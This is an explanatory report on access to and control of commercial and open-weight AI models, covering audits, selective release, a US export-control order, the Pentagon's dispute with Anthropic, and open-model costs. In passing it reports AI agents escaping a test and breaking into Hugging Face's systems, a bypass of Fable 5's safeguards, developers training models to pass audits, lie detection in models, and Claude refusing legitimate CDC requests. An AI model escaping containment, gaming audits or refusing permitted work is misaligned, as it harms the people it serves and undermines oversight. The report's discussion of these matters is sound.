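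Research on AI is hard to repeat partly because models are retired, but other causes may matter more. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce 69 software studies that had used OpenAI's services. The researchers could reproduce only two, and those only partially, but they found that the studies largely had the same problems as other research in the field. Better record-keeping would solve some of those problems, but it wouldn't restore access to a retired model.

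### What outside auditors can test

An auditor with only API access can send inputs and study outputs, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes this from white-box access, which also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune the model. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" to mean access to training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests.

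Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why black-box tests miss problems. Nobody can try every input, so a rare failure may never appear. An auditor may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that the provider could remove tomorrow. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, and use fine-tuning to look for dangerous abilities that the model does not normally show.

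*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as a necessary minimum because it works on any kind of model, carries less risk of leaking secrets and tests what the system actually does. Such testing can catch many faults. For example, the records firm could send its assistant a thousand old planning questions and count the wrong answers without knowing anything about the model's weights.

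Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) suggest in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the kind of access an auditor needs depends on the question. They ran simulated audits, varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large an auditing program it could train.

| Audit question | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Do average predictions differ between two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditing program |
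| Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to something else? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four open language models | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more data and computing power |

In the lie-detection task, more computing power helped the auditor detect kinds of lies it had not trained on, but seeing more of the model did not always help. The first two tasks used tiny models, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. They still suggest that a company unwilling to open up its model could bargain by giving an auditor more free queries and computing power. This would be a good substitute when checking for discrimination but a poor one when checking whether the company is cheating.

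Companies still decide how much outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that access is often limited to an API and depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, from an API with minimal information to full internal access. Semafor reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026).

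Even a serious incident does not guarantee outside investigators much access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

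OpenAI's services agreement also forbids customers to bypass its safety measures, so an auditor without the company's permission is not allowed to test whether they work by trying to bypass them.

A developer can keep a model's weights secret without imposing these limits. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which auditors run whatever tests they like on a model but cannot copy it. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer a testing program to run for them. The developer would keep the control that structured access requires, and outsiders could still check the model's internal workings.

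### Nadella's warning about absorbed expertise

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, raised a broader worry about renting in his essay of 14 June 2026, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". He warned that companies in every industry could give up value to "a few models that eat everything they see", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. If what a firm's employees know can be absorbed into models and sold to everyone, the firm has nothing special left to offer. Nadella compared this to the towns that lost their industries to outsourcing while national economic figures looked healthy, and argued that the public would not tolerate it.

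The essay, which climateerinvest (2026) excerpts at length in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, proposes as a remedy that each firm own the system around the model. Under this proposal, a firm should keep its own tests of what counts as good work, its own practice tasks for training models and its own searchable store of knowledge. By the essay's test, a firm is independent if it can replace the general-purpose model without losing the expertise it has built up.

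Microsoft would profit if companies took this advice. Ojha notes in *Satya's Convenient Truth* that it sells the software employees work in, the cloud that holds their data, and tools for managing AI agents, but thinks Nadella is probably right anyway. A US government order that month had effectively taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market (Fortune, 2026), which showed customers how suddenly access can end. But a commenter on Ojha's essay points out that Microsoft's tools may be replaceable too, since a firm that can plug any model into them may also be able to plug the same model into someone else's. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it stands to gain even if model developers capture most of the value.

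Under their contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, which makes the most direct form of Nadella's fear less likely. But a provider can still see which kinds of application sell well, hire experts in the same field to write training examples, and launch a competing product. Anthropic released legal and financial tools in February 2026, and shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell. Brookings thought the fall was probably an overreaction, because law firms and banks will still want outside suppliers to check software they rely on for important work.

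### The records firm and the four meanings

Renting has greatly widened the use of AI. The firm has no chips and no AI researchers, yet it can offer a small town council a service that only a large organisation could have commissioned a few years ago. Suppose each question involves 3,000 tokens of instructions and records and a 300-token answer. At roughly 2025 prices of $1 per million tokens sent and $3 per million received, each question costs about 0.4 cents. If 100 councils each ask 1,000 questions in a month, the total bill is $390.

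The firm also does some of the development. It decides which records the assistant searches, what the assistant does when it finds nothing, and how to test the answers. This is skilled work, and the firm can take most of it to another provider if it follows Nadella's advice and keeps its own tests. But the firm cannot find out why the model misreads old handwriting, remove an unwanted behaviour from the weights, or keep using a well-performing version past its retirement date. It also cannot use the model's answers to build a competing model.

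The firm's profit depends heavily on terms it does not set. If each council pays $100 a month, the firm earns $10,000, and the $390 bill is less than 4% of that. If customers come to expect an agent that reads whole case files and uses 20 times as many tokens, the bill rises to $7,800, which leaves $2,200 for five people's wages and everything else. A 30% price increase would then push the bill to $10,140, more than the firm's income. The firm could get 14 days' notice of the increase, while its contracts with the councils may fix their price for a year. Competition between providers makes such an increase less likely. A cheaper model may also do the job just as well, and the firm keeps a good share of its income as long as it can choose between providers and models.

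Renting the model gives the firm almost no say in how it is governed. The firm can complain or leave, which may influence the provider if enough other customers do the same. It has no vote on which uses the provider bans, which models the provider retires or what the next model is trained to do. The councils have even less influence, because their contract is with the firm. If the assistant misreads a resident's application, the resident can complain to the council, and the council can complain to the firm. The firm can rewrite the assistant's instructions, but only the provider can change the model.

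## Selective release and government control of access

The records firm can at least rent any model its provider sells to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model it would offer only to customers it chose. Two months later, the US government began deciding who could use the next version.

### Mythos Preview and its chosen users

Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the same ability to break into a hospital or a power company. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence, so that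 they could repair their software before other developers released similar models.

Eleven partners joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received. In 2025, customers on the OpenRouter marketplace had paid an average of about $1 per million tokens sent and $2 to $4 per million received, so the price alone would have kept out many small firms.

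In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie accept that it made sense to start with the makers of the most widely used software, but object that a private company alone was deciding whose systems to defend first. They also point out that about 50 organisations cannot supply the specialist knowledge needed to protect medical devices, industrial controls or regional banks. An attacker with that knowledge could do a lot of damage with such a model.

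ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, considers the restriction practical for security but objects that it runs against democratisation and adds to the market power of companies that are already large. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, compete with security firms that Anthropic left out. Four of the launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom) also supply Anthropic with computing power or equipment. Almost anyone choosing companies with important software would include these four, so the overlap is not evidence of favouritism, but it does mean that the benefits went largely to companies that were already powerful.

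The size of the chosen partners' head start is unclear. Schneier and Lie note that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. If those models are nearly as good, the partners gained less from early access, but Anthropic also had less reason to restrict it.

Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations, which partly answers Schneier and Lie. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Setting priorities this way is sensible, but it favours large organisations by design. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools. In October it began letting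 security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

### The June export-control order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5, released to a small group of vetted organisations, was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

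| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A small group of vetted organisations |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issued its order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | The department allowed a partial return | No customers | More than 100 US organisations, once Anthropic reconnected them |
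| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls | No customers until the next day | The same US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 | The public worldwide | Vetted organisations |

The order relied on export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. The law also covers "deemed exports", which occur inside the United States. If a company in Chicago gives controlled technology to a Canadian employee on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada.

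*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of these powers to control a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The guide warns that the rules can apply to API calls as well as direct logins. A company might therefore need a licence if one of its internal tools passed a foreign employee's question to Fable 5. This is difficult to police because an API key identifies the customer's account but not the user's nationality.

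According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers, had identified the weakness.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

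Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the bypass was, because most of the public information about it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back on sale. The government's broader worry was that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

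Anthropic had also helped make the government's case by saying in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and by advertising Fable 5 partly for its safeguards. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," said the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others suspected a political motive, because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

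On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, partially restored access to Mythos 5 by letter. Under its terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), organisations named in an annex no longer needed a licence for the model, nor did their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees. Everyone else still needed one. The letter covered more than 100 US institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Until then Anthropic had chosen which organisations could use its Mythos models, but now they also had to be on a government list.

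Lutnick withdrew the controls four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. He also wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Alignment with US interests is a much broader aim than fixing one weakness, and Lutnick did not say who would define those interests.

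### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

The government also influences releases without compelling developers. On 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. According to MeriTalk, a news service that covers government technology, developers can give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release so that officials can look for national security and cybersecurity risks.

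Later that month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The request is some evidence that officials were worried about advanced models in general and were not only punishing Anthropic.

OpenAI could presumably have refused, since it had not received an export-control order. But it had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market within hours, which would make any company think carefully before refusing. For customers, a request can have much the same effect as an order, and it is harder to challenge because a customer kept waiting has no formal decision to take to court.

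The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for American legislators updated in October, reports complaints about how the Commerce Department decided to lift its controls on Anthropic's models. Some analysts called the process opaque and doubted that it would support a stable industry that people could invest in. The briefing lists a new regulatory approach to AI as an option for Congress.

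### Customers outside the United States

A customer abroad depends on both its provider and the government of the provider's country. In June, Indian developers lost access to Fable 5 overnight, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode at a G7 meeting as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI, a news site.

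The immediate damage was limited. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did those of other American companies. A software firm in Bangalore that had built its product on Fable 5 could have switched to a slightly weaker model and returned to Fable 5 in under three weeks. The disruption would have been much worse if the firm had needed Fable 5's particular abilities or if its software could not easily change models.

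Switching providers protects a customer against one provider's decisions, but much less against a government with power over several. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China. A European company that wants to be safe from an American order can use a Chinese model, which may expose it to the Chinese government's decisions, or accept a less capable model from elsewhere. This is a large part of the case for national computing programmes.

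Providers also exclude countries on their own initiative. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic still reaching it from China. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the company operates, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group cannot use Claude even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

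One reason Anthropic gave for its rule was that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also has a commercial interest in keeping Claude from Chinese developers, who might use its answers to train competing models. Developers can evade these bans, and Anthropic says Chinese developers have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do so. The bans work best against ordinary businesses that follow the rules.

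### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic, objected to the company's terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they could use Claude Gov, a version made for national security work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

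In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second argument is central to the disagreement, because a promise to obey the law does not protect people from uses the law does not yet cover.

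The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

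A supply-chain-risk label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might, for example, sabotage a product or use it to spy. Hegseth applied the label to Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement law, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
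| First decision | Blocked the label temporarily on 26 March | Refused to suspend the label on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck the label down on 27 August | Upheld the label by 2 to 1 on 25 September |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |
| Practical effect | Contractors can do other business with Anthropic, and civilian agencies can use Claude | The Pentagon can keep Claude off its own systems |

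In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after two of the three actions it was defending. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. The government later backed away from this claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or technically enforce its own restrictions, so the Pentagon already had far more control over Claude Gov than an ordinary API customer has over the model it uses.

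Lin also found the government's behaviour inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the same product, and the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract after applying the label. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's constitutional right to free speech, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting.

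In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao thought it reasonable to label a supplier that insisted on such restrictions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important military operations to fail. This concern applies even without remote access, because a developer's training can make a model refuse a task. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

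The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the 2018 law more narrowly. She thought Congress had been concerned with hostile states and suppliers that might secretly tamper with a product, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced its own contract. She describes Anthropic's conduct better than the majority does, although the majority is right that a military needs to know in advance what its tools will refuse to do. The Pentagon could have met that need by buying from another company.

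It was already doing so. By May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their models and services on classified systems, and in September its chief technology officer said that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic. Anthropic does not seem to have suffered much financially. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion shortly before the February announcements to more than $47 billion by May, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February. A smaller company with one large government customer would have found it much harder to refuse.

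On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

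### Whether government control is democratic

There is a reasonable democratic argument for Hegseth's position. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and can remove that president at the next election, but nobody elected Anthropic. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". If Seger and colleagues were right to criticise Stability AI and OpenAI for deciding alone how to release their models, the same criticism applies to a company that decides alone how a military may use its model.

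But an elected government can also act undemocratically. Seger and colleagues judge governance by who takes part in a decision and whether the procedure is fair, and the June order does badly on both. The Commerce Department acted without a public hearing, gave Anthropic no detailed reasons and used private talks to settle the conditions for ending the controls. Americans who used Fable 5 had no way to object beforehand. Users in other countries had even less influence, because they cannot vote in American elections.

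The Pentagon dispute followed a better procedure once it reached the courts. Both sides had to present evidence, and the judges published their reasons. But the first court took six months to issue a final ruling, and the conflict between the two rulings is still unresolved. Judges can also decide only whether the government broke existing law, not whether the army should use AI to select targets.

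At present, the protection Anthropic wanted depends on whether a company is willing to lose a customer over it. Bills by Senators Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand would put some limits on military AI into law. For example, Slotkin's would stop the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance, and Schiff's would require a named human commander to keep final authority over the use of force. If Congress passed such limits, they would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

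The government has also protected its own access as a customer. According to Constantin, a presidential memorandum in June required vendors to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. Ordinary API customers have no comparable protection, and the government can order a provider to cut them off.

Government control of this kind is easier when only a few companies hold the most capable models. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 away from users around the world by writing to one company, Anthropic, which could switch off every copy they were using. It could not have done the same to a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

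## What open-weight models change and what they leave concentrated

A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running the model after the developer retires it, raises its price or receives a government order. API customers have no such security. But few organisations own enough chips to run a large model, and far fewer could train one, so critics doubt that publishing weights does much to spread power over AI.

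### What counts as open

Developers call a model "open" when they have published anything from the weights alone to every part of the system.

| Kind of release | What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | The weights | Run and adapt the model | Llama 2, Mixtral |
| Open source, by the 2024 definition | Also the training code and detailed information about the data, on terms that allow any use | Also study how the developer trained the model, and train variants | OLMo, Pythia |
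| Open including all data | Also the complete training data | Also repeat the training, with enough compute | GPT-Neo |

The 2024 definition comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the usual definition of open-source software since 1998. Open-source programmers must publish their source code, the form in which they would change the program themselves. A language model has no exact equivalent, because nobody writes its weights by hand. OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the weights, the code for preparing data and training the model, and all the data they can legally share. They must also say where to find data that is public or on sale, and describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records. A hospital could then use that description to build a similar dataset from its own patients' records.

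Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports critics' objection that a model is not open source unless all its data is public, since otherwise nobody can fully reproduce or check it. The OSI replies that this rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, while closed developers kept training on everything else. Others dislike a single threshold. Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the database company Percona, wanted a spectrum, according to ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) describes several graded scales that researchers have proposed.

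Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) argues that the definition is most useful for establishing what is not open source. When OSI volunteers tested models against it, Llama 2 failed, although Meta had advertised it as open source. BLOOM, a volunteer-built model from 2022, would probably pass only with a different licence. The dispute over data matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on pirated books, but much less to a business that wants to stop renting models from OpenAI, because the business needs only a model's weights and permission to use them.

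Permission to use an open-weight model can have conditions. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), most companies can use the model free of charge, but any company with more than 700 million monthly users on the release date must ask Meta, which can refuse for any reason. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same clause. When the threshold first appeared in 2023, Fortune (2023) noted that it seemed to rule out Snapchat, which had 750 million users. The clause therefore lets Meta give its model to start-ups and still refuse it to the companies best placed to use it to compete with Meta.

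The Llama 3.2 licence also requires anyone who distributes a product containing the model to display "Built with Llama". Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. Meta cannot remove the files itself, but a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect would probably comply. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, asked for less when it released its Kimi K2 model in 2025. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the only extra requirement was that businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name.

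### Widder, Whittaker and West's argument

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) make the best-known case against treating openness as democratisation in *Open (For Business)*, a preprint that became an article in Nature. They accept that the most open models offer three benefits: outsiders can inspect them (transparency), reuse them (reusability) and build on them (extensibility). They then list what is needed to make and run a large AI system, and ask how much of it a developer gives away by publishing a model.

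Compute is the clearest gap. A published model does not come with the chips to train its successor or to serve the existing model to millions of people. Even non-profit developers usually rent computing power from large technology companies. Much of the software that gets the best performance from the chips ties users to one supplier. Nvidia's CUDA, for example, works only on Nvidia's chips.

Open datasets need a lot of work before they are useful. BLOOM's developers combined 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand. Developers also need people to label examples, compare answers and remove disturbing material. OpenAI hired workers in Kenya through an outsourcing firm to do some of this work. Companies publish very little about such labour, and critics rarely count that as a lack of openness.

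The preprint also covers what companies gain by being open. Most AI researchers write their programs with PyTorch, a free set of tools that Meta created and still helps pay for. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in 2023 that PyTorch had been "very valuable for us" because outsiders' work fitted easily into Meta's own systems. Google designed its equivalent, TensorFlow, to run well on the TPU chips it rents out. Widder and colleagues see the same pattern in Android, the phone system that Google published openly. That openness attracted developers and phone makers, but Google and Apple still ended up dominating the market.

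While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google warned of "a chilling effect on open collaboration", and GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, argued for exempting open-source AI. Meanwhile OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, wanted licences or audits for models much more capable than its own. Microsoft stood to benefit from both positions. An exemption could hurt small firms if it shifted legal duties from the company that trained a model to the firm that adapted it.

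*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024) concludes that openness alone "does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". Its preprint describes the fullest kind of openness as necessary, but not sufficient, for a level playing field.

The argument about compute has held up well. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. The argument about lobbying is weaker, since a rule that suits Google may also suit a non-profit. The claim that products built on open models are "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" has held up worst. It was fair when most of them used Meta's Llama, but many now use models from Moonshot, which has no search engine, social network or phone operating system.

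Moonshot also needed much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the calculations that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Building a model like this is still far beyond a university's means, but a company does not have to be as rich as Google to do it.

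### The cost of running a large open model

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least 13 of them. The model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress, and more of it for longer documents. Suppliers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, so a buyer would probably buy 16.

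Developers can shrink a model's files by storing each weight less precisely. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits each. According to Willison, the published files take up 1,560 gigabytes, which works out to about 4.5 bits per weight. Holding them in memory still requires at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

The small firm that sells a planning-records assistant to councils would pay about $390 a month for API access to a closed model. Thirteen chips at $30,000 each would cost it $390,000, equal to a thousand months of API bills, before electricity and maintenance staff.

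Renting the chips from a cloud company spares the firm from buying them, but it still pays for the hours when no clerk is asking a question. Thirteen chips running all month come to about 9,500 chip-hours. To match its $390 API bill, the firm would have to rent each chip for about 4 cents an hour. At that price the cloud company would need more than 80 years to recover what it paid for the chip, so the real price must be far higher. Even if the firm's assistant used 20 times as many tokens, renting would cost more than the API unless each chip rented for 82 cents an hour or less.

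An API is cheaper because thousands of customers share the same chips. The firm can get the same saving without owning chips by paying a hosting company for each token from an open-weight model. If the host raises its prices, another can offer the same model. Running a large model privately makes sense mainly for organisations that can keep the chips busy or that have records they cannot send to anyone else.

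Smaller machines are becoming a realistic alternative. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. It uses only 42 billion weights for each token, which reduces the computation, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Apple says that four Macs produce more than 36 tokens per second, according to the news site AiSeek (2026). The records firm's 100,000 monthly answers of 300 tokens would require about 47 tokens per second during office hours. Four Macs could therefore come close to serving all 100 councils, provided the model did not write out long reasoning before each answer.

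### Leaving a provider without leaving the model

The strongest argument for open weights is that they let a customer change hosts without changing models, even if the customer never runs a model itself. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf in 2025, Windsurf had to move many of its users to a different model. If Claude had been open-weight, Windsurf could have sent the same requests to another host and kept its instructions and tests.

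An open-weight model also lets a company keep the improvements it makes. *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (吴, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes how Harvey, an American company that makes AI for lawyers, trained its Tenet model from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Harvey spent about two months training it in roughly 1,750 practice environments that imitated legal work. In Harvey's own tests, Tenet fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as the original Kimi K3, and about 20% more tasks in drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts. Harvey would still have Tenet if Moonshot went out of business, whereas a model fine-tuned through an API stays with the provider.

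Open models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones, because customers could switch. Some of the benefit therefore goes to people who never use an open model. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

Open-weight models most certainly benefit researchers, who can save a copy and repeat an experiment years later. Providers have already shut down many of the closed models used in published studies. Researchers also get the white-box access that auditors of closed models usually lack, but they cannot trace a fault to the training data unless the developer has published that data too.

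### Downloads, usage and the gap with closed models

Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a larger share than any other country's. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a Chinese ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. Neither figure measures the number of users, because a company's automated systems can download the same model hundreds of times and a single copy can serve a million people.

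Usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, is a better guide. According to People's Daily, its customers used 119.1 trillion tokens from Chinese models in the week of 9–15 November 2026, and Chinese models had ranked first for 29 weeks. OpenRouter's total for all models in 2025 was a little over 100 trillion. But the newspaper does not give the Chinese models' share, and some of those models are closed. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. People's Daily puts token use within China alone at more than 500 trillion a day, about 30 times the average daily use of Chinese models on OpenRouter that week.

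Both sources are Chinese state media and have an obvious interest in the story, but their account fits what Western companies have disclosed about their own products. According to 吴, Cursor and Cognition in the United States and Cosine in Britain have built coding models on Kimi models.

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as an open model on a set of tests, then counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), scored 51 in June 2026, which put it 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

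| What the tests measured | Who measured it | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, August 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 4–7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

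Epoch AI's figures come from its *Open-weight models*, and the British figures come from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

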